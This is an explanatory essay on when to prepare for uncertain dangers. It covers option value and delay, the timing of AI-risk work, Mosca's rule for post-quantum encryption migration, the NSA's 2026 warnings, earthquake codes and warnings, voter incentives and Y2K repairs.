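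One such change is growth in the value at risk, which can make it better to delay a measure that already passes the benefit-cost test. With a 7% discount rate and a building whose value grows by 2% a year, the retrofit is worth $109,000 today, $9,000 more than it costs. But a year's delay would save $7,000 in interest and give up only $6,000 of protection. The owner does best to wait eight years, until a year of protection is worth more than $7,000. Waiting raises the gain, valued today, from $9,000 to about $12,700.

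Knowledge can change too. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more gives delay a value of its own. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a developer who leaves a wilderness alone can still build on it later, but can't restore it after building.

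Suppose a town could build a $10 million sea wall now, or wait a year for a survey of the nearby fault. The survey is equally likely to show that the fault is active, which would make the wall worth $24 million, or inactive, which would make it worth nothing. Building now has an expected gain of $2 million. Waiting, and building only if the fault is active, has an expected gain of half of $14 million, or $7 million, minus about $500,000 for the year without protection. The town should wait, even though building now also has a positive expected gain.

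The town gains by waiting only because the survey is coming. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people would learn nothing in another year, the option to wait has no value. Some knowledge comes only from doing the work, as Y2K programmers found when they began counting the dates in their own programs. This is a reason to start, at least on a small scale.

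Irreversibility can also favour either preparing now or waiting. In the wilderness case, caution meant leaving things as they were. In disaster planning, a town can't recover the money it spends on a wall, but it also can't bring back people who drown because there was no wall. The theory alone doesn't settle which loss matters more, because that depends on their sizes.

### Which work to do first

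In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. His main argument for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to judge how likely it is and what would help. In his example, someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

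Ord gives four reasons for working sooner. People who are heading in the wrong direction gain more from correcting their course early. Someone who improves her skills early has longer to use them. Early work can also multiply, since an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some projects have stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end cannot make up the lost time. Ord is least sure of this last reason. The business examples he knew of suggested that such projects need a head start of a couple of years at most.

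Ord concludes that general groundwork should come first and research on particular dangers later. He suggests that specific research done now might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while recruiting or choosing a better direction now might have ten times the value. These are guesses, and Ord allows exceptions. Some early specialist work may be necessary to find out whether a danger is credible or to make other scientists take it seriously. He also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and a shorter period would weaken the case for delaying specific research.

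Ord later added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours early work on specific dangers. If a danger comes sooner than people expect, few will have worked on it, so each extra hour will have mattered more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the danger arrives in five years, after 100 person-years of work, and a 90% chance it arrives in thirty years, after 10,000, and that each doubling of total work does the same amount of good. An extra person-year is then worth a hundred times as much if the danger comes early. Work done now helps in both cases, while work done in twenty years helps only if the danger comes late. Even if nearsightedness cuts the value of today's work in the late case to a tenth, a person-year now is worth about eleven times as much as one in twenty years. If the chance of early arrival were only 1%, the two would be worth about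 the same.

The table sets out which features of a problem favour each side.

| Feature | Favours starting now | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None, or shorter than the lead time | Reliable and longer than the lead time |
| Stages of work | Each must follow the last | Many people can work at once |
| Knowledge | Comes from doing the work | Arrives with time |
| What nobody can undo | The harm | The commitment |
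| Yearly chance | Steady, or high already | Low now and rising later |
| Tools | Mature | Quickly getting better or cheaper |

### Too early and too late

Advocates of an early start also argue that starting too late costs more than starting too early. In the maximin example, the town's $10 million defences would cut the damage from a disaster by $900 million. Starting five years too early would cost the town about $1.6 million in interest at 3%. If the yearly chance of disaster is 2% and the work takes ten years, starting five years too late would raise the expected loss by about $70 million before discounting. On these figures, the town should begin at once unless the yearly chance is below roughly 1 in 2,000.

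How much worse it is to start late than early depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of preparing. For the apartment owner, starting five years early costs about $16,000 in interest, and starting five years late costs $30,000 in lost protection. The second figure is only about twice the first, so an error in the estimated chance of a catastrophe could make starting early the more expensive mistake.

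Interest is not the only cost of starting early, because the money may also go to the wrong measure. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives an example in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to replace RSA, the oldest practical method of public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over an open line. The replacement was a newer and more efficient method that uses elliptic curves. By 2015 the agency was worried that quantum computers might break both methods. It advised anyone who had not yet switched to spend little on switching and to save the effort for methods that quantum computers could not break. Organisations that had ignored the 2005 advice had therefore avoided the cost of an upgrade. Bellovin reads the agency's guidance of December 2026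 as meaning that some elliptic curves are weaker than experts had thought, while RSA with long keys is still acceptable.

### The fire alarm

Some people who accept all this still say that no one can do anything useful yet about a danger they understand poorly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, replied to them in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks.

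Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky infers that people were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving the building socially acceptable because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

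He then argues that there will never be such an alarm for AGI, and that people who say "not yet" are in practice waiting for one.

- Distance alone is a poor excuse. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who had really decided to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when, and people who say "later" seldom have one.
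- Even inventors misjudge how near their inventions are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one.
- Progress depends on the people who know the most, so everyone else will be more surprised than they are.
- Researchers judge the distance by how hard the work feels with today's tools, though a graduate student can soon do in a week what a whole field could barely do five years before.
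- Confident long-range forecasts often have no model behind them. At a conference Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence he got two hesitant answers. One concerned a language test on which a new program did unexpectedly well within months.

Yudkowsky concludes that people will be able to dispute any sign of AGI until AGI exists. He advises people who intend to work on the problem later to spend a couple of hours every six months coming up with the best plan they can, and to publish it.

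One could object that Yudkowsky chose his historical examples because the forecasters were wrong. People have also predicted inventions that arrived late or never. He partly concedes this, noting that some who said "decades away" were right, and that being right feels the same from the inside as being wrong. His evidence therefore shows that expert confidence is a poor guide to timing. This is a reason not to rely on a late arrival, but it does not show that the arrival is near.

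The spaceship story is closer to Y2K than to AGI because everyone in it knows that the ship is real and when it will land. Like the five-step argument, the story shows that a long wait is no reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show that there is useful work to do. Ord's nearsighted researcher, for example, also started early and wasted a decade.

A government can act without an agreed alarm if it decides beforehand which sign will trigger which measure. Yudkowsky asks for such a schedule and complained that nobody had written a convincing one. Writing one takes little effort, as does following his advice about two hours every six months. His essay argues strongly against never thinking about a distant danger, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to prepare for one.

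### Encryption and Mosca's rule

The world is now slowly replacing its encryption to prepare for an event with no known date. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect bank logins, private messages and power grids by relying on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve. A large quantum computer, which would calculate with the quantum states of particles, could solve them, but nobody has built one large enough. In 2024 NIST published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and which quantum computers should not be able to break.

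People compare the switch with Y2K because in both cases most of the work is finding every place that needs changing. Daly (2026), in *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that Y2K repairs cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, or up to about $1.1 trillion in today's money.

Broken encryption is harder to plan for than Y2K because nobody knows when it will happen, and it may go unnoticed. A payroll program that mishandles a date produces wrong payslips, but a spy who breaks a code keeps quiet about it. Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, which engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". Fixing systems only after they fail would not protect messages already copied.

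The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a rule, which he set out in a 2013 talk and again as Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. It is already too late to protect everything if

*x* + *y* > *z*

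The last message under the old encryption will be sent *y* years from now and must stay secret for *x* years after that, so that encryption has to remain unbroken for *x* + *y* years. The table assumes that migration takes eight years and that the encryption will be broken in fifteen.

| Data | Secrecy needed (*x*) | Migration (*y*) | *x* + *y* | Compared with 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's orders | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years to spare |
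| Hospital records | 25 years | 8 years | 33 years | 18 years too late |
| State secrets | 75 years | 8 years | 83 years | 68 years too late |

"Too late" here means that some data will be exposed, but migration is still worthwhile. If the hospital starts now, every record it sends after the eighth year will be safe, provided the new encryption holds. Each year of delay adds a year of records that a thief could eventually read. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) concludes that the deadline has already passed for records that hospitals keep for 25 to 50 years, and that the most sensitive data should move first. If *y* alone is greater than *z*, the old encryption will be broken while working systems still depend on it, putting those systems at risk as well as old secrets.

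The rule treats *z* as a known number, but nobody knows it. If the code has a 2% chance of being broken each year, it has about a 49% chance of being broken within the hospital's 33 years and an 18% chance within the shop's ten, the same as for the ten-year preparation. *GAUGE* (2026) gives a more general version, in which an organisation should migrate once the probability of a code-breaking machine passes a threshold. Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the date is certain.

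Since *x* and *y* vary so much, one deadline cannot suit everyone. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) notes that industrial control equipment and embedded chips have life cycles of 10 to more than 20 years, which slows their migration. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that Bitcoin and Ethereum could finish migrating by about 2031 if they started in 2026, years before 2035, an optimistic date for a quantum computer. In its model, they are in danger only if their users argue until about 2033 and the computer arrives early. That estimate counts only the risk from quantum computers, and a new mathematical method could break a code sooner.

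### November and December 2026

On 16 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic privately sent a group of cryptographers some results that its AI had found, and it published them on 30 November. The results concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which several of NIST's new standards depend. The main result is a method that a quantum computer could use to attack certain structured lattices. Enlarging systems based on these lattices in a certain way would increase their security much more slowly than experts had believed.

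The practical effect was small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest version of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible. The group still expected the new attack to improve.

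The review group still recommended against waiting for better standards, because delay would prolong the use of systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break. It also advised combining methods that depend on different kinds of mathematics, so that one can protect data if another fails, and designing systems so that engineers can replace any single method quickly. Such designs weaken the option-value argument for waiting, since an organisation that can easily change its encryption commits itself to much less by choosing now.

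A more urgent warning followed on 2 December, when NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for quick upgrades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA the same day urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to new encryption. NSA warned that equipment bought without it might need costly replacement. An executive order of June 2026 had already required federal agencies to finish the switch by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

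The NSA did not disclose the discoveries. It told operators to remove several common methods but did not call them broken, so outsiders had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred that the most widely used elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

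The warning acted partly as the kind of fire alarm Yudkowsky describes. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch the same day. The warning came before any publicly known attack, so institutions can sometimes sound an alarm in time. But the agency that issued it had access to secret findings, and a remedy already existed, so the warning was much easier to act on than one about AGI would be.

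Mark Horvath, an analyst at Gartner, told Daly that only about 15% of the firm's clients were taking the threat seriously, had set money aside and had started to migrate. The share among all companies may be quite different.

Bellovin points out that most people do not need the 75 years of secrecy that NSA wants for some of its secrets, so they do not necessarily need to move as urgently. For an organization with five years to spare under Mosca's rule, rushing could cost more than waiting. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. But the organization has less time to spare if the code is already weaker than it assumed. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know what they found, moved the completion of their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

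## How earthquake preparation reduces harm, and why it is neglected

Strong earthquakes test buildings somewhere in the world every year, whereas nobody has yet tested new encryption against a large quantum computer. Engineers have learned from earthquakes for about a century and know fairly well which preparations work, but it is harder to get people to pay for them.

### What each kind of protection does

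Land-use rules keep buildings off the most dangerous ground. A fault that breaks the surface can tear a house in two however strong it is, and loose, wet sand can behave like a liquid when shaken, so foundations sink into it. Since 1972 California has required developers to look for active faults and barred them from putting most new buildings that people will occupy across one. These rules don't reduce the shaking, which spreads for many miles, and they do little for suburbs already built on the Hayward Fault.

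Building codes set a minimum strength for new buildings. Ordinary buildings mainly have to hold up their own weight, but an earthquake pushes them sideways, so codes require bracing, steel inside concrete and firm ties between walls and floors. The benefit arrives slowly. If a city replaces 1% of its buildings each year, 74% will still predate a new code after 30 years.

Retrofits strengthen older buildings. San Francisco required them for many wooden apartment blocks with weak ground floors in April 2013, on the anniversary of the 1906 earthquake, and screened thousands of buildings, according to elmerdata. But a retrofit protects only against the weakness that engineers had in mind. In the 1970s California tied together the road sections of the Cypress Structure, a two-deck motorway in Oakland, because an earlier earthquake had shaken bridge spans off their supports. In the 1989 Loma Prieta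 earthquake the supports failed instead, and the upper deck fell on the lower one, killing 42 of the 63 people who died that day.

Early warning works because an earthquake sends out weak waves that travel at about 6 kilometres a second and destructive ones that travel at about 3.5. Sensors detect the fast waves, and a computer sends out an alert that can reach people before the slow ones. In an earthquake off northern Japan in December 2025, the alert went out 4.1 seconds after the first detection, according to Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. Suppose the nearest sensor is 30 kilometres from where the fault starts to slip, so the fast waves reach it after 5 seconds. With the same 4.1-second delay, the alert would go out about 9 seconds after the earthquake began. A town 100 kilometres away, where the strong shaking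 arrives after 29 seconds, would get about 20 seconds' notice. Anyone within about 32 kilometres would get none, and the shaking is usually worst there. When another earthquake struck off the same coast in April 2026, the alert went out 19.8 seconds after the first detection, according to Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*. That delay would give the town in the example only about 4 seconds' notice.

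Twenty seconds of warning is enough to slow a train, but it won't stop a weak building from collapsing. Alerts can also be wrong. On 16 October 2026, Japan's system forecast the strongest possible shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 under Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and hardly anyone in Japan could feel it, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes, but it had already disrupted trains. The agency blamed two separate malfunctions and finished the repairs a month later, as News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reported.

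Drills teach people what to do with the time they have. The city of Kamaishi had trained its pupils to run for high ground without waiting for instructions, and nearly all of its roughly 2,900 schoolchildren survived the 2011 tsunami. At Okawa Elementary School, teachers kept the children in the playground for about 50 minutes while debating where to go, and 74 pupils died. Drills don't reach short-term visitors, however. Japan regularly drills its schoolchildren but has done much less to prepare foreign visitors, according to *Japan's disaster plans fail to keep pace with tourist boom* (Ryall, 2026).

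Emergency crews can treat the injured, put out fires and restore water, but they arrive too late for most people under a collapsed building. In the 1995 Kobe earthquake, most victims died within minutes, and neighbours and relatives freed most of the people who were rescued alive from the rubble. Fire can do as much harm as shaking. The 1906 San Francisco fires burned for three days and destroyed more than 28,000 buildings. According to elmerdata, the official scenario for a magnitude 7.0 rupture of the Hayward Fault includes about 450 large fires, with homes losing water for an average of six weeks.

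Insurance pays for rebuilding but doesn't prevent damage, except when insurers charge less for stronger houses. Only about one in ten California homes has earthquake cover. The owner of a $500,000 house with a 15% deductible would pay the first $75,000 of repairs. Insurers are also wary, because one earthquake can bring claims from a whole city at once. California law required companies selling home insurance to offer earthquake cover with it. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, many of them cut back on selling home insurance in the state, so the state had to set up its own insurer.

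### What a building code promises

Modern building codes are meant to keep people alive in an earthquake, but not to ensure that ordinary buildings are usable afterwards. In most of the United States, engineers aim for at most a 1% chance that a new building will collapse in an earthquake within 50 years, and at most a 10% chance that it will collapse if it undergoes the very rare shaking shown on the official maps.

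Making a building strong enough to stay undamaged in an earthquake would cost a great deal, so engineers let the frame bend instead. Bending steel absorbs energy, as the front of a car does when it crumples in a crash. American rules therefore allow the best steel frames to have a design strength of one-eighth of the force they would face if they never bent. If an earthquake would push a rigid building with a force equal to its own weight, say 10,000 tonnes, the engineer may design the frame for 1,250 tonnes. The real frame is usually two or three times stronger than that, and it withstands the earthquake by bending. Afterwards the building may lean, with cracked walls and broken pipes, and the owner may have to pull it down.

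The February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people, 115 of them in one badly designed office block. Most other modern buildings stayed standing, so people could escape, but owners later demolished more than half of the larger concrete buildings in the city centre.

Many people don't realise that building codes work this way. Keith Porter, the engineer who led the American study of mitigation, has found "some tension" between current codes and the performance that people say they would accept, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Researchers Seek New Ways to Improve Earthquake Risk Communications*. California sets stricter requirements for hospitals, because people need them most just after an earthquake. But San Francisco's rules require the same strength of a 50-storey tower as of a five-storey building, as PreventionWeb points out. In the Hayward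 scenario, some of the city's tall buildings are unusable for most of a year.

### Learning from failure

Engineers wrote much of the modern building code in response to particular collapses. On 10 March 1933 an earthquake at Long Beach, near Los Angeles, killed about 120 people and destroyed some 70 schools. It struck at 5:54 p.m., a few hours after pupils had gone home. Within a month California passed a law that put the design and inspection of public schools under state control. No school built under that law has collapsed in an earthquake, although large California earthquakes have also mostly come outside school hours.

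The 1971 San Fernando earthquake showed that new buildings could fail too. It killed more than 60 people, most of them in a veterans' hospital from the 1920s, but it also wrecked Olive View, a concrete hospital that had just opened. On Olive View's lower floors, columns with widely spaced steel hoops burst apart, while those with a tight steel spiral around the concrete cracked and tilted but still held up the floors above. Codes soon required closely spaced steel in such columns, and a 1973 state law required new hospitals to be able to keep working after an earthquake.

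The rebuilt Olive View hospital was very close to the source of the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Its frame, designed to prevent the structural failures of 1971, survived some of the strongest shaking ever recorded at a building with hardly any damage. But pipes broke, water poured through the wards, and staff had to evacuate the patients.

The Northridge earthquake also exposed an unsuspected weakness in welded steel frames, which engineers had regarded as the safest kind because steel bends so well. Inspectors who looked behind walls and fireproofing found cracked welds between beams and columns in more than 100 buildings. None of these buildings had collapsed, but the joints had snapped where the designers expected the steel to bend. During six years of federally funded research, which included breaking full-sized joints in laboratories, researchers traced the cracks to brittle weld metal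 and the shape of the joints, among other causes. One remedy was to trim the edges of the beam a short way from the column, so that the beam bends there and the weld is protected.

Exactly a year after Northridge, the Kobe earthquake killed more than 6,400 people in Japan, most of them in old wooden houses with heavy tiled roofs. Buildings that met Japan's 1981 code did far better than older ones, so the main lesson was to retrofit the older ones. A law passed later that year promoted retrofits, and in 2000 the government also tightened the rules for joints in new wooden houses.

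This record is the best reason to trust seismic engineering. Engineers were wrong about schools, hospitals and steel frames, and each time they found the mistake in a real building, where they could measure it, test a repair and change the rule. This process depends on earthquakes that are common enough to learn from and limited enough for people to recover and apply what they learned. It is less useful where engineers have little experience. For example, no earthquake as large as San Francisco's in 1906 has yet struck a city full of modern American skyscrapers.

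### Similar hazards, different death tolls

In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed at least tens of thousands of people. The government put the toll at 316,000. Six weeks later a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, struck Chile and killed about 525. Chile had a strict building code, revised after earlier disasters, and its law held a building's original owner liable for structural failure for ten years. Haiti had no national code, and many people had built their homes from weak concrete blocks under heavy concrete slabs.

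Preparation explains only part of the gap. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and began about 25 kilometres from the crowded capital, while Chile's was offshore and deeper, so the shaking in the two countries' cities differed much less than the energy released. Haiti's came on a weekday afternoon and Chile's at about half past three on a Saturday morning. Chile was also more than ten times as rich per person, and many of its people remembered the great earthquakes of 1960 and 1985. Some of Chile's preparation also failed. The navy cancelled its tsunami alert too early, and the waves killed about 150 people.

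Turkey illustrates the difference between writing a building code and enforcing it. The country had a modern code, revised in 1998, 2007 and 2018, but more than 50,000 people died there when earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck the south on 6 February 2023. Builders had often used poor concrete or too little steel, and governments had repeatedly let owners legalise unauthorised buildings for a fee, most recently in 2018. The shaking in places such as Antakya was also stronger than the code had assumed, so some buildings that met the code would have failed as well. No buildings collapsed in the town of Erzin, whose mayor said he had never tolerated illegal construction, but geologists gave much of the credit to its firmer ground.

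Wealth and honest enforcement usually go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 2011, the engineer Nicholas Ambraseys and the seismologist Roger Bilham tried to do so by comparing each country's corruption with the level expected from its income. They found that 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes over the previous three decades had occurred in countries more corrupt than expected.

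The cleanest comparison of building codes comes from Mashiki, a town in southern Japan where two strong earthquakes struck 28 hours apart in April 2016. Government researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 wooden buildings in the town centre. About 28% of those built before the 1981 code had collapsed, compared with 9% of those built between 1981 and 2000 and 2% of those built after the stricter rules of 2000. Age may explain some of the difference, since old timber rots, but the buildings stood in the same streets and underwent similar shaking.

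### When the event is larger than the design

A defence built for one size of event can fail suddenly when a bigger one comes. The fishing town of Taro, on Japan's north-eastern coast, lost most of its people to tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, and spent decades building sea walls about 10 metres high. The 2011 tsunami poured over them and killed nearly 200 residents. The first official warning had forecast a wave of only 3 metres for that coast, well below the top of the walls, and some people saw no need to leave.

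A defence can reduce harm even when it fails. The tsunami broke Kamaishi's huge offshore breakwater, which the government had finished only a few years before. Japanese port engineers estimated that the breakwater still cut the height of the wave at the shore from about 14 metres to 8 and delayed the flooding by six minutes. In the village of Fudai, a mayor had insisted on a floodgate more than 15 metres high, which critics thought a waste of money. In 2011 the floodgate kept the water out of the village centre, and the village lost only one man, who had gone to check his boat. Fudai had prepared for a larger wave than Taro had, but it was also lucky that the wave wasn't even larger.

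Protection may also draw people into danger. By the 1950s the American geographer Gilbert White had noticed that flood losses kept rising despite heavy government spending on levees, partly because people built homes and shops on the land behind them. The levees stopped the small floods that would have kept people aware of the risk, and a flood large enough to overtop them then destroyed much more. A sea wall can have the same effect on a coastal town. Stronger houses pose less of a problem, because a house shaken beyond its design limits is damaged but doesn't flood the neighbourhood.

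### Voters and preparedness

Governments neglect preparation even though it works and often pays for itself. One explanation is that voters give them little reason to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with the federal money the county had received for disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before the election. They followed the same counties over time and removed national swings to avoid confusing the effect of the money with a county's usual politics.

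Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 a person, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

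Healy and Malhotra also found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage over the next four years, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one election cycle. Including later years, and assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, they estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in total.

The $15 estimate is imprecise. The margin of error on its first step alone gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent in one cycle, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, and the authors concede that the next project would probably return less, because governments may already have chosen the most urgent ones. Much of the money went to flood control and similar work, so the figure is weak evidence about earthquake preparation in particular.

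Voters rewarded relief spending only when it came as payments to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore care more about receiving money themselves than about whether it is spent after a disaster, and a government might get some credit for preparedness by offering homeowners grants for retrofits. The data can't confirm this because the government made too few such payments.

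Other research suggests that voters care more about preparedness than their votes imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings can be true, because a voter may want flood defences without knowing which politician funded them, but is likely to remember who sent her a relief cheque.

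### Residents and probabilities

Better information about the risk doesn't seem to make people much more likely to prepare either. Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu (2018), in *Effects of Acknowledging Uncertainty about Earthquake Risk Estimates*, gave 750 San Francisco Bay Area residents different versions of a forecast of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The versions gave a chance of 20%, 70% or an implied certainty over 10 or 30 years, and in some the experts admitted they were unsure. The admission made the experts seem more honest and open, but neither it nor the stated chance changed people's intentions to prepare. The stated chance only slightly changed how large they thought the risk was.

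Benefit-cost analysis justifies spending five times as much on a certain earthquake as on one with a 20% chance, but the residents didn't reason that way. Some may have already decided what to do, since such forecasts are familiar in the Bay Area. The study also measured intentions, which are often stronger than later behaviour, so it gives no reason to hope that the numbers changed what people did. Hands-on training and face-to-face advice have a better record of getting households to act.

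Experience can also mislead people, because a near miss tends to reassure them unless they can picture the disaster that almost happened. The researchers Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine facing a hurricane and to decide whether to leave or buy insurance. Those who learned that earlier storms had spared the house were less inclined to protect themselves, even when it had escaped by luck. The effect reversed when the story made clear how close the earlier storm had come to causing a disaster. Californians saw the 1933 Long Beach earthquake as a narrow escape from a worse disaster, because anyone could picture the ruined classrooms full of children.

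### The price of a warning

Japan has recently tried issuing warnings of earthquakes that probably will not happen. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the Nankai Trough, and the meteorological agency issued its first advisory that a megaquake there had become more likely, though the chance was still low. The advisory covered 707 municipalities and lasted a week, and no megaquake followed.

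The warning visibly disrupted daily life. People hoarded food, some trains slowed or stopped, and the prime minister cancelled a trip abroad. In Kochi, a prefecture facing the trough, at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings in the summer holiday season, at a cost of about 140 million yen (nearly $1 million), according to NDTV. The benefits were smaller than officials had hoped. In a University of Tokyo survey reported by The Japan Times (2024), 80% of people knew of the warning, but about a fifth of those took no specific action. Ohtani and Hayashi, in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, found that the warning had little effect on people's preparedness. In November 2024, The Japan Times reported that more than 60% of the municipalities that answered a government survey had been confused about how to respond.

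Some seismologists also doubted the reason for the advisory. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024) pointed out in *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 strike that spot every 30 years or so, probably without setting off a megaquake. (This is Ross Stein, not Seth Stein, the critic of hazard maps.) In December 2024 the government promised prompt joint press conferences and clearer guidance on what people should do differently during an advisory.

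Japan runs a similar system for its northern coast, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck two days before the March 2011 disaster. The agency first used it in December 2025, and officials said residents stayed calm, according to The Independent. It issued another advisory on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, and asked people in 182 municipalities to be ready to evacuate. Officials put the chance of a megaquake in the following week at about 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times (Newsday, 2026). The agency lifted that advisory after a week as well, according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026).

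If the 1% estimate is right, about 99 in 100 such advisories will pass without a megaquake, and the chance that ten in a row will is about 90%. A quiet week does not show that the advisory was a mistake. But residents may well see each one as a near miss that turned out fine, and take the next one less seriously.

Whether an advisory is worth its cost depends on what people do during the week. Suppose a megaquake would kill 20,000 people, roughly as many as died in 2011. A 1% chance of one means 200 expected deaths. If the advisory led people to keep a bag by the door and check their route to high ground, and this reduced deaths by a tenth, it would save 20 expected lives, worth $200 million at $10 million each. These steps cost almost nothing, so the advice is worth giving every time. Closing beaches, railways and hotels along half the country's coast could easily cost more than $200 million,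 so officials would need a higher chance than 1%, or a deadlier earthquake, to justify it.

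## Whether the Y2K repairs were needed

The quiet of 1 January 2000 is even harder to interpret than a quiet week after one of Japan's megaquake advisories, because people had spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand. Engineers who did the repairs see the calm as the result of their work. Critics reply that most of the money went on preventing failures that would have been minor and easy to fix afterwards.

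### A date calculation that goes wrong

Suppose a customer deposited $10,000 in a bank account at 5% interest on 15 December 1999, for repayment on 15 January 2000. The deposit lasts 31 days and earns $10,000 × 5% × 31/365, or $42.47. Many programs stored dates as six digits in the order year, month, day, so these two dates were 991215 and 000115. A program that assumed every year began with "19" would place the repayment on 15 January 1900, which is 36,493 days before the deposit. It would calculate interest of minus $49,990, so the customer would appear to owe the bank almost four times her deposit.

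Ross Anderson, later a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was working for a bank in 1986 when it began installing accounting software with two-digit years. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls his manager's warning that the software would fail for 180-day deposits 180 days before the end of the century, then for 90-day deposits, and finally for ordinary accounts. The directors had already approved the software and refused to reconsider. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a great deal of money on repairs.

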